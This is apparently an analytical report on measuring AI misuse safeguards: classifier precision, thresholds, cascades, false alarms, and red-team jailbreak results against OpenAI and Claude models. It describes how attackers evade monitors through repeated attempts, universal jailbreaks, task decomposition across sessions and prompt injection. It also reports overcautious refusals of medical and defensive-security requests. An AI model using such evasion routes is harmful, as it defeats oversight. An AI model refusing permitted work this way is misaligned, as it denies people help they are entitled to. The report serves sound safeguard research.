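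Even that limit is optimistic, because it treats the plans as independent, and 280 of the 288 were copies of one template with different gene names. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 144 benign prompts, so even a perfect score on them couldn't rule out a rate of about 2%.

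### Reporting precision at several base rates

Since nobody knows the base rate exactly, a tester can calculate precision for a range of plausible rates. Two 2026 papers from neighbouring fields do this.

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) discuss defences against fraudsters who use faked voices and video. In their example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and allows 99% of legitimate calls has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are. They recommend stating precision over a plausible range of base rates, with separate figures for different kinds of request if their base rates differ. They also warn that tests built from deliberately difficult harmless cases may exaggerate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Calculating precision from Google's 6.7% false positive rate on harmless security questions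 would therefore give a figure that is too low for coding traffic in general.

Tuzhykov applied the same idea to a commercial filter. For each kind of harm, he calculated precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. To allow for sampling error, he made cautious estimates, using the lower end of the confidence interval for recall and the upper end of the interval for the false positive rate. On English messages about gambling harm, the filter raised no false alarms, so its precision on the test set was 100%, but the cautious estimate was 20.0% at a base rate of 1% and 73.4% at 10%. For social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money or access, precision was 95.7% on the test set, but the cautious estimate at a 1% base rate was 8.3%.

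Biology and cyber classifiers probably face base rates much lower than 1%, which makes small test sets even less useful. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, the gambling result would guarantee a precision of only about 0.2%.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases and also flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the opposite.

An invented classifier shows how steep the trade can be. Suppose the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred four standard deviations higher. This is very good separation. With 10 million conversations and 1,000 harmful ones, four possible thresholds give these results:

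| Recall | Harmful conversations missed | False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.93% | 92,600 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.33% | 32,800 | 2.7% |
| 76% | 239 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 13% |
| 61% | 389 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 38% |

Testers often show this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

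The invented classifier has a nearly perfect area under the ROC curve, 0.998, but all four thresholds in the table lie within the leftmost 1% of the chart, where a reader can hardly tell them apart. The area is also the same whether harm makes up half of all traffic or one conversation in a million, so it can't show how many alarms will be false.

A precision-recall curve makes the problem much easier to see. For this classifier, precision falls from 38% to 1% as recall rises from 61% to 95%. The tester has to draw the curve for a realistic base rate, though, because on a test set that was half harmful, precision would be about 99% or higher at all four thresholds.

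A high ROC AUC also doesn't show that the company has chosen a good threshold. For gambling harm, the filter Tuzhykov tested had an AUC of 1.000, so every harmful message scored above every harmless one. It still missed 14.4% of the harmful messages, because its rule for recommending action didn't divide the messages at the point where the scores separated the two groups.

Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve, while improving the classifier gives it a better curve. Anthropic has done both. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says it made the safety margin of its cyber classifiers much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It retrained its biology classifier to recognise harmless requests more accurately, aiming to reduce false alarms without missing more misuse.

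Marshall and colleagues compared 52 models and found signs across the industry that models can refuse more dangerous biology requests without refusing more benign ones. Readers need both error rates to tell whether a safeguard has improved or only its threshold has changed.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

In principle, a company can work out the best threshold from how bad each error is. Let *C*(FP) be the cost of a false alarm and *C*(FN) the cost of a miss, and suppose a conversation has probability *q* of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*(FP), because the flag is a mistake if the conversation is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of *q* × *C*(FN). Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

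*q* > *C*(FP) / (*C*(FP) + *C*(FN))

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and if it is 999 times as bad, anything above 0.1%. Low precision can therefore be a reasonable choice when misses are much worse than false alarms.

For the invented classifier, the best of the four thresholds depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total harm from both kinds of error is lowest at the threshold with 76% recall. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold with 90% recall is best, and if it is as bad as 10,000, the one with 95% recall is best.

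The rule works only if *q* is calibrated, meaning that among real conversations given a probability of 2%, about 2% are harmful. A classifier's raw score often isn't calibrated for real traffic. Suppose a classifier learned from examples that were half harmful, and it gives a conversation a 99% chance of being harmful. The evidence in that conversation favours harm by 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real conversations is harmful, the odds of harm before looking at the conversation were 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 101, which is about a 1% chance that the conversation is harmful.

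Precision averaged over all flagged conversations can hide a badly placed threshold. Even if 16% of flagged conversations are harmful, the share among those just above the threshold may be far lower, perhaps 0.1%. The cost rule applies to these borderline conversations, because a small change in the threshold would affect only them.

The best threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, wrongly banning a user does 100, and a brief pause for a second check does 1. The company should then pause an answer when the probability of misuse is above about 0.1%, but ban a user only when it is above about 9%. One classifier can therefore have a low threshold for pausing an answer and a much higher one for acting against an account.

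The consequences of errors and the base rate also vary with the request. Linder and colleagues propose judging cybersecurity requests by five properties, including offensive risk, defensive benefit and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for such help. This kind of policy could justify blocking a request that defenders rarely make and allowing one that they make every day, even if both contain the same suspicious wording.

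Quantifying the harm of a missed biological attack is much harder than applying the formula, and companies have mostly used simpler rules. For ChatGPT Agent's topical classifier, OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted the resulting false alarms. When Anthropic's researchers compared classifier designs, they instead fixed the refusal rate at 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations and then measured how many attacks got through.

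Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad missed attacks are relative to false alarms, even if nobody states it. Kramár and colleagues, who developed Google's probes, gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. If the weights apply to error rates and 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the tenfold weight seems to put users' convenience ahead of safety.

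When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, it explained that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". In terms of the rule, it judged a miss to be so harmful that even a small chance of one justified a block. In the apps, blocked requests fell back to a weaker model, which also made each false alarm less disruptive.

### How errors combine in a cascade

In a cascade, a harmful case gets caught only if every stage flags it. The total recall is therefore a product:

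total recall = (first-stage recall) × (second-stage recall on harmful cases that passed the first stage)

The first stage's recall is therefore the most that the whole cascade can reach.

False positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the main benefit of a cascade. Suppose the first stage passes on 96% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. The second stage then catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. With the same 10 million conversations as before:

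| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Passed to the second stage | 960 | 500,000 | 0.19% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 864 | 5,000 | 15% |

Total recall is 86%, and the total false positive rate is 0.05%. The second stage has a fairly ordinary false positive rate of 1%, but harm is 19 times as common in the traffic it receives as in the full traffic. In practice, its false positive rate may well be higher than it would be on the full traffic, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that most resemble misuse.

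ChatGPT Agent's two recall scores can't be multiplied in this way because they come from different test sets. If both had come from the same harmful cases, we could use them to set limits on the cascade's total recall without testing the cascade separately. The total couldn't be higher than the lower score, or lower than the sum of the two scores minus 100%, which is the result when the stages miss entirely different cases. With scores of 96.0% and 83.8%, the total would lie between 79.8% and 83.8%. If the topical classifier recognised only 80% of the forbidden content, the total could be as low as 63.8%.

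### Prompt and answer checks that miss the same cases

Companies can also run two checks and flag a case if either one detects it. The combined recall is then at least as high as the better check's, and if the checks fail independently, the combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show how far a real system can fall short of this, assuming that the prompt, answer and overall figures all use the same cases and that "overall" counts a case as caught if either check flags it. In cybersecurity, the prompt check missed 25.1% of harmful cases and the answer check missed 20.2%. Independent failures would have given a combined recall of about 95%:

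1 − (0.251 × 0.202) = 0.949

The reported figure was 80.6%, which means that the prompt check missed about 96% of the cases that the answer check had missed.

Under the same assumptions, the biology checks' misses overlapped less, and the prompt check caught about half of the cases that the answer check missed.

| Domain | Recall if failures were independent | Reported recall | Correlation between misses |
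|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 98.7% | 94.8% | 0.39 |
| Cybersecurity | 94.9% | 80.6% | 0.82 |

A correlation of 0 would mean no connection between the misses, and 1 would mean both checks missed exactly the same cases. OpenAI doesn't publish the individual results, so readers can't check whether the shared misses come from a weakness in the monitor or from conversations that are hard to judge.

Running a second check also adds false alarms. Among 1,000 harmful cyber conversations like those in OpenAI's test, the prompt check would catch about 8 more. If it also wrongly flagged an additional 0.01% of 10 million harmless conversations, that would add 1,000 false alarms. The prompt check could still be worth running, because flagging the prompt can stop an answer before the user receives any of it.

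A company can instead require both checks to agree before it blocks anything. This reduces both false alarms and recall. GPT-5.6's activation classifiers work similarly, pausing an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. The second check helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both flag a harmless question because it contains the word "exploit", the user still gets blocked.

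### False alarms in medicine and biology

The clearest measurements of what a very low threshold does to legitimate users come from tests of Claude Fable 5. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the version from before Anthropic's August update eight sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

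| Question set | What it tests | Fable 5 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about published research | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 12.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. On MedQA, Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. All three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

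The refusals seemed to depend on the subject of a question rather than any danger in it. Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. On RareBench, it refused nearly all cases involving inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, while most of the cases it answered in one group involved autoimmune diseases in adults. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refused a third.

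Okonkwo and colleagues rewrote the RareBench prompt in neutral language, without asking the model to act as a clinical decision system. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before, so rewording the question would rarely have helped a doctor.

The study measured the whole system, and outsiders can't confirm that the classifiers caused every refusal. The RareBench refusals contained no text, which suggests that something blocked the answer before the model began writing. Anthropic's documentation described a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 for blocked requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in the 1,945 refusals they recorded through the programming interface. For software built on that interface, a false alarm could mean no answer instead of a slightly worse one from the fallback model.

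These percentages show how a small overall false positive rate can fall heavily on one group. They don't measure the rate for ordinary traffic, where few people ask about metabolic disorders. Anthropic acknowledged that even after the August update, Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. It gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Similar work today could involve the kinds of request the classifier blocks.

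Blocks that follow a company's policy don't count as false positives, but they add to the burden on biologists. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 149 of the benchmark's 398 dangerous prompts concern dual-use research that a model should refuse for the general public but allow for verified researchers.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude from the wide differences between companies that there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology research prompts, points out that nobody has even established whether cautious filters mainly prevent serious harm or mainly obstruct legitimate research. Obstruction is easier to measure than prevented harm, but for scientific tasks *RefusalBench* found no shared evidence behind companies' claims that their newer models refuse fewer harmless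 requests.

### False alarms in cybersecurity

Security workers have faced similar problems for longer. In the student competition data from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models from 2024 refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests from people defending networks against a live attack, counting evasive answers as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

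The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation and 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. These were mostly the models' own refusals, so the rates don't measure the performance of the separate classifiers that companies use now.

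Newer classifiers still block a good deal of defensive work, partly by design. In a guide to Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists debugging, incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses that the classifiers should allow. It classes as low-risk dual use the scanning of publicly accessible systems and the discovery of flaws that other models can already find, and says that it blocks "a large fraction" of these requests as a safety margin. A tester who counted these dual-use requests as harmless would measure much lower precision than one who counted them as forbidden.

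Anthropic said that the cyber classifier it added after the jailbreak report of June 2026 flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not give a rate for these extra false alarms.

One practitioner told SecurityBrief that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in the practitioner's own testing. Often, a term such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, was enough to send a request to a weaker model. The reported rate and the practitioner's experience can both be accurate, because a rate across all users would understate how often the classifier stops people who write about software flaws all day, and a rate per session would differ from a rate per request.

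OpenAI measured how much authorised security testing GPT-6 Astra's ordinary restrictions prevent. Under those restrictions, the model completed 7.4% of a set of tasks that involved attacking a system to test its defences, compared with 76.9% under the looser restrictions for vetted defenders. Most of this difference probably reflects deliberate policy, so it wouldn't appear in a false positive rate.

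Long tasks make even rare false alarms noticeable. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless steps, an agent that takes 500 steps has about a 22% chance of triggering at least one false alarm:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.22

This assumes that the alarms are independent, but they probably cluster in certain tasks, so some users would see many and others none. According to Axios, Astra users in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. A company that reports a false positive rate for single messages could therefore greatly understate how often its safeguards interrupt a day's work.

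## What recall on a fixed test says about determined attackers

Each new attempt gives an attacker another chance to get past the classifier, just as each new request gives an honest user another chance to trigger a false alarm. Recall measures the share of harmful cases in a test set that the classifier catches, but attackers don't pick their requests at random from that set. They keep trying until something gets through, then reuse whatever worked.

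Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful cases, 50 for each of 20 ways of disguising a request. A classifier that catches every case in 19 of these disguises and none in the other has a recall of 95%. So does a classifier that misses 5% of the cases in every disguise. An attacker needs at most 20 tries to find the first classifier's blind spot, and after that every request disguised that way succeeds. Against the second classifier, the attacker needs about 20 tries for each new answer.

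Testers could show the difference by reporting both the average recall and the lowest recall for any one disguise. The results would still cover only the disguises that somebody had thought to include.

### How repeated attempts erode a 95% recall

If a classifier catches each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

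1 − *r*ⁿ

With a recall of 95%, ten attempts give an attacker a 40% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

| Recall | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 693 |

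The top row uses the recall that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6's monitor in cybersecurity. The table assumes the protected model never refuses, so it overstates the risk from a system whose model also refuses most attempts.

OpenAI produces a similar curve from actual attacks when it tests its models' refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, it used attackers that probe the model over several turns and change their strategy based on its answers. When attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI runs this test without the classifiers. The same curve for the whole system would be much better evidence about a persistent attacker than the monitor's recall is.

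### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula overstates the chances of an attacker who just repeats a request, because the same text will usually get the same verdict. It understates the chances of one who learns from each block, since they can change one thing at a time and keep the changes that help. Recall on stored conversations doesn't measure this kind of adaptation, as OpenAI warned when it tested its o3 monitor on finished conversations.

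The company can also learn from failed attempts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an article published shortly before the model's release, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI's monitors use more context for these accounts. An attacker's early failures can therefore make later attempts harder.

Bans have a larger effect. Suppose recall is 95% and every blocked attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban. The attacker's chance of getting one answer before losing the account is:

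0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%

If the attacker needs ten separate answers, the chance of getting all ten on that account is 0.34¹⁰, or about 1 in 48,000. Without bans, the attacker would need about 200 attempts on average. This is a good reason to treat blocks and bans as part of the defence, even though neither changes the classifier's recall.

An attacker using a universal jailbreak triggers few blocks, so the company has little reason to look at the account. Searching for the jailbreak may still attract attention. OpenAI tested this for ChatGPT Agent by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every red-teamer active in those two days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. However, people who spend their days trying to get forbidden biology answers are probably easier to spot than someone who arrives with a working jailbreak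 and uses it sparingly.

### Measuring how much work an attack takes

A patient attacker can eventually find some attacks that the classifier misses, so red-teamers measure how hard these are to find and what the attacker gains from them. The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with every safeguard running.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls each. The jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections.

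Long tasks help the defender here, because the monitor gets many chances to stop them. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls, any flag ends it, and the safeguards flag each call independently with probability *q*. To cut the success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, *q* has to satisfy:

(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰ = 10.0 / 83.0, so *q* ≈ 1%

A monitor that flagged only about one call in a hundred could therefore stop most of these tasks. The final score of zero is also less reassuring because OpenAI had already seen this attack and adjusted the safeguards to stop it.

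The CyberGym test also measured how much capability the model kept after the jailbreak. The unmodified model completed 83.6% of the tasks, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. Recall doesn't measure whether a jailbreak preserves capability, which matters because some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so badly that they are of little use, as Anthropic's researchers found with two attacks on Claude Opus 4.

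A third measure is how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The best-known comparison is in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a publicly known weakness, and the later one took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and with these jailbreaks the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

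The 40-fold increase applies to a well-defended subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads UK AISI's red team, said that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours of work, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. It found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, so companies can't expect models to become more robust just by becoming more capable.

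Expert hours are easy to understand but very noisy. If every hour of work has the same small chance of success, a single search that takes 6 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 237 hours for the average search time. A difference between 6 and 7 hours for two models therefore means nothing on its own. The time also depends on the tester's experience and on how strict the definition of success is. The 27-hour and 100-hour figures from Anthropic's bounty programme came from different testers working on different questions, so they don't show that Anthropic's classifiers were 5 or 15 times as strong as OpenAI's.

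In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. An attacker with such a tool can replace some expert time with computing, so the number of hours a human needs could overstate how hard an attack is.

The last measure is how quickly the company repairs a weakness. Imagine an attacker who searches for *H* hours, uses the resulting jailbreak until the company fixes it *R* hours later, and then starts again. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is:

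*R* / (*H* + *R*)

| Hours to find a jailbreak | Fixed after 6 hours | Fixed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 6% | 19% |

Fast repair helps a lot if attackers take a long time to find the next jailbreak. If a small change to the old attack defeats the repair, *H* shrinks and the benefit disappears. *R* also includes the time the company takes to notice a jailbreak. OpenAI looks for new ones on social media, in its traffic and through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report them. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private avoids detection through social media and the bounty programme. For Astra, OpenAI runs a response team around the clock. It reports that it fixed the jailbreaks found in its tests, but not how long each fix took, so outsiders can't fill in this formula for any real model.

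### Red-teaming results for OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has published red-teaming results for each of its major releases since ChatGPT Agent:

| Model | Testers | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | UK AISI | 7 universal attacks in biology over four rounds | OpenAI patched all 7 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk | OpenAI patched each one or judged the content to be allowed |
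| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI | A universal cyber jailbreak, after 6 hours of expert work | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final version |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked to mitigate the reported jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Four private organisations | None that met the severity criteria | None needed |
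| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | New jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits | OpenAI added protections against them |

UK AISI began by testing OpenAI's o3 model with an earlier version of the safeguards. The seven attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI needed to patch that product too. A jailbreak first used on one system can therefore also work on a later one.

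The figure of 16 dangerous submissions out of 179 (9%) can't be used to calculate recall or an attack success rate, because red-teamers chose which conversations to submit and OpenAI doesn't say how many unsuccessful attempts they made. The red-teamers considered 110 of the submissions unsafe. They sent the other 69 for review although they thought the answers were safe, in 25 cases because they thought the model had been too cautious. The dangerous submissions are still useful for finding faults to repair.

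FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent another 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses that let its testers get past some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the system resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models, but warned that it relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

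UK AISI's jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step work with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final changes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem, so readers have no independent evidence that the jailbreak was fixed.

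Other outside testers attacked the model before launch, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every high-severity jailbreak they had found and verified. In biology, expert testers could sometimes get past the model's own refusals, but the reasoning monitor caught the important cases. These are retests of known attacks, so they show that OpenAI fixed specific faults.

**GPT-5.6.** Three months later, UK AISI again bypassed the safeguards, and did so in every round of testing. Some of its jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. These jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to mitigate them, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

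The earlier calculation suggests that the monitor's average recall in cybersecurity had little to do with the success of these attacks, although at 80.6% it was the lowest overall figure that OpenAI had published. If a task takes 200 tool calls, a monitor that flags even 1% of them will stop most attempts. A jailbreak can complete such tasks reliably only if the monitor's recall on that jailbreak is close to zero, whatever its recall on OpenAI's test set. Raising the average from 80.6% to 95% would have helped against these attacks only if the additional detections included them.

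The results also don't show that the GPT-5.6 safeguards were weaker than those for GPT-5.5. UK AISI had more experience with OpenAI's systems by the time it tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI gives no exact search times for GPT-5.6 to compare with the 6 hours for GPT-5.5.

The results for GPT-6 Astra were better. OpenAI reports that none of the older cyber jailbreaks it retried led to a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working exploits. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed there, which is some evidence that OpenAI had blocked more than the exact wording of each attack.

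The private testers found no qualifying jailbreaks, but that result depends on what they counted. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. Testers then rated its severity by how much it degraded the model's ability. A jailbreak that worked on one narrow task, or that left the model confused, might not qualify. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four organisations spent. If they had worked for 300 hours in total, finding nothing would show with 95% confidence only that a qualifying jailbreak takes more than about 100 hours to find on average.

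OpenAI also lists no jailbreak test of Astra by UK AISI, the group that had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. The improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra could therefore come partly from a change of testers. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks, so the outside testers' clean result isn't evidence that none existed.

Part of Astra's improvement seems to come from the model itself rather than its classifiers. Without the classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts in OpenAI's fixed collection of jailbreaks, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had kept the attacker model that wrote half of these prompts out of Astra's training, which makes the test harder to pass by memorising known attacks. But the prompts still couldn't change in response to Astra's refusals.

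### Later results and results for Claude

Better resistance to jailbreaks in one release doesn't guarantee it in the next. In November 2026, OpenAI changed the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after seeing that the models' resistance had fallen. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for reporting the drop plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

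UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following month. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models successfully attacked a simulated company network that contained no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't measure how well they work. It does show that an attacker could gain much more than a year earlier from a jailbreak that preserves the model's full ability.

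UK AISI has published less about Claude. In its review of 2025, it says that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't break them down by company. Most of the detailed evidence on Claude's classifiers therefore comes from Anthropic's own bounty programmes.

### Did the testers have an unfair advantage?

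OpenAI points out that UK AISI's testers had information that real attackers lack. For GPT-5.6, they could see the policy, the monitor's reasoning and, immediately after each attempt, how the classifiers had labelled it. In earlier biology work, OpenAI also gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some protections and enforcement so that testers could examine one part at a time.

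This access must have saved the testers a lot of time. An ordinary attacker who gets no answer may not know whether the model refused or a classifier intervened, and can't read the reason. A tester can see which part of the system blocked the request and work on that part alone. Testers also don't have to worry about losing their accounts. They are unusually skilled too, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a comparable jailbreak.

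Nobody has published how much the access speeds up the search. If an outsider needed ten times as long, the 6 hours for GPT-5.5 would become 60, or a week and a half of full-time work. In its own account of biological misuse, OpenAI assumes an attacker who persists for weeks or months, and such a person could probably spend that long. If an outsider needed 100 times as long, the search would take 15 weeks of full-time work with a risk of a ban throughout, which would deter many more people.

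The advantage also applies only to finding a jailbreak. Once someone has found one, others can use it without seeing the policy or the monitor's reasoning. UK AISI's expert needed just 10 minutes to break the earlier system in its comparison because a weakness in that system was already public. Many people can search at the same time, and only one of them has to succeed and share the result.

Privileged testing is still the better way to find faults before release. Davies says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that his team shares what it finds with the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Slower testing would leave more faults for attackers to find. But a company that wants to claim that beating its safeguards takes real attackers a certain amount of effort needs a different test, in which skilled people use ordinary accounts, see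 only what customers see and lose their accounts when the company catches them.

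## Harmful projects spread over many messages and accounts

A red-team test with ordinary accounts would measure how many attackers the company catches. Most published recall figures are based on prompts, answers or conversations instead, and the same classifier can get very different scores depending on which of these counts as one case.

Suppose ten attackers each send 100 harmful messages, and a classifier flags five messages from each of them. It catches 50 of the 1,000 messages, so its recall per message is 5%. But if one flag is enough to identify an account, its recall per account is 100%.

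Suppose one careless attacker sends 910 harmful messages and nine careful attackers send 10 each. If the classifier flags everything from the careless attacker and nothing from the others, its recall is 91% per message and 10% per account.

The choice also matters in real tests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports a replay of attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on a model without the paper's probe. Originally, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. With the probe, 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering a flag by the end of the answer. The attempts targeted 88 forbidden behaviours, and for 16 of these (18%), at least one successful attempt escaped the probe. The probe therefore scores much better per attempt than per behaviour, even though the agent had no chance to adapt to it.

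### Projects without a harmful message

Some harmful projects contain no message that breaks the rules. In a decomposition attack, someone divides a forbidden task into requests that the company would allow individually, then combines the answers. A test that labels each message separately would mark all of these requests as harmless, so a classifier could have perfect recall on that test and still miss the entire project.

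*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against thirty targets around the world. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

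In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful task into separate requests. They tested nine models on two tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when a single prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the requests were sent one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each request was sent in a new conversation. Splitting didn't meaningfully help against two of the nine models.

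### Whether a flag comes in time

An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, published in October 2026, scores the timing of alarms in about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using tools. The transcripts cover two kinds of attack. In decomposition, a user leads the agent through a harmful task in 3 to 13 requests. In prompt injection, the user is honest, but a tool result such as an email contains a harmful instruction from someone else.

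The decomposition part has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. It also has a second version of each harmful task with harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 shortened copies that end with the agent refusing. The injection part has 1,881 transcripts in which the agent follows the planted instruction and 947 in which it refuses. The tasks come from two older datasets, but Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote most of the agent's replies and simulated the tools.

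The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen use a language model, each with different instructions, to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript progresses, and the other three use ready-made safety classifiers. They ran all 14 language-model configurations on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and the main ones on eight more models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5.

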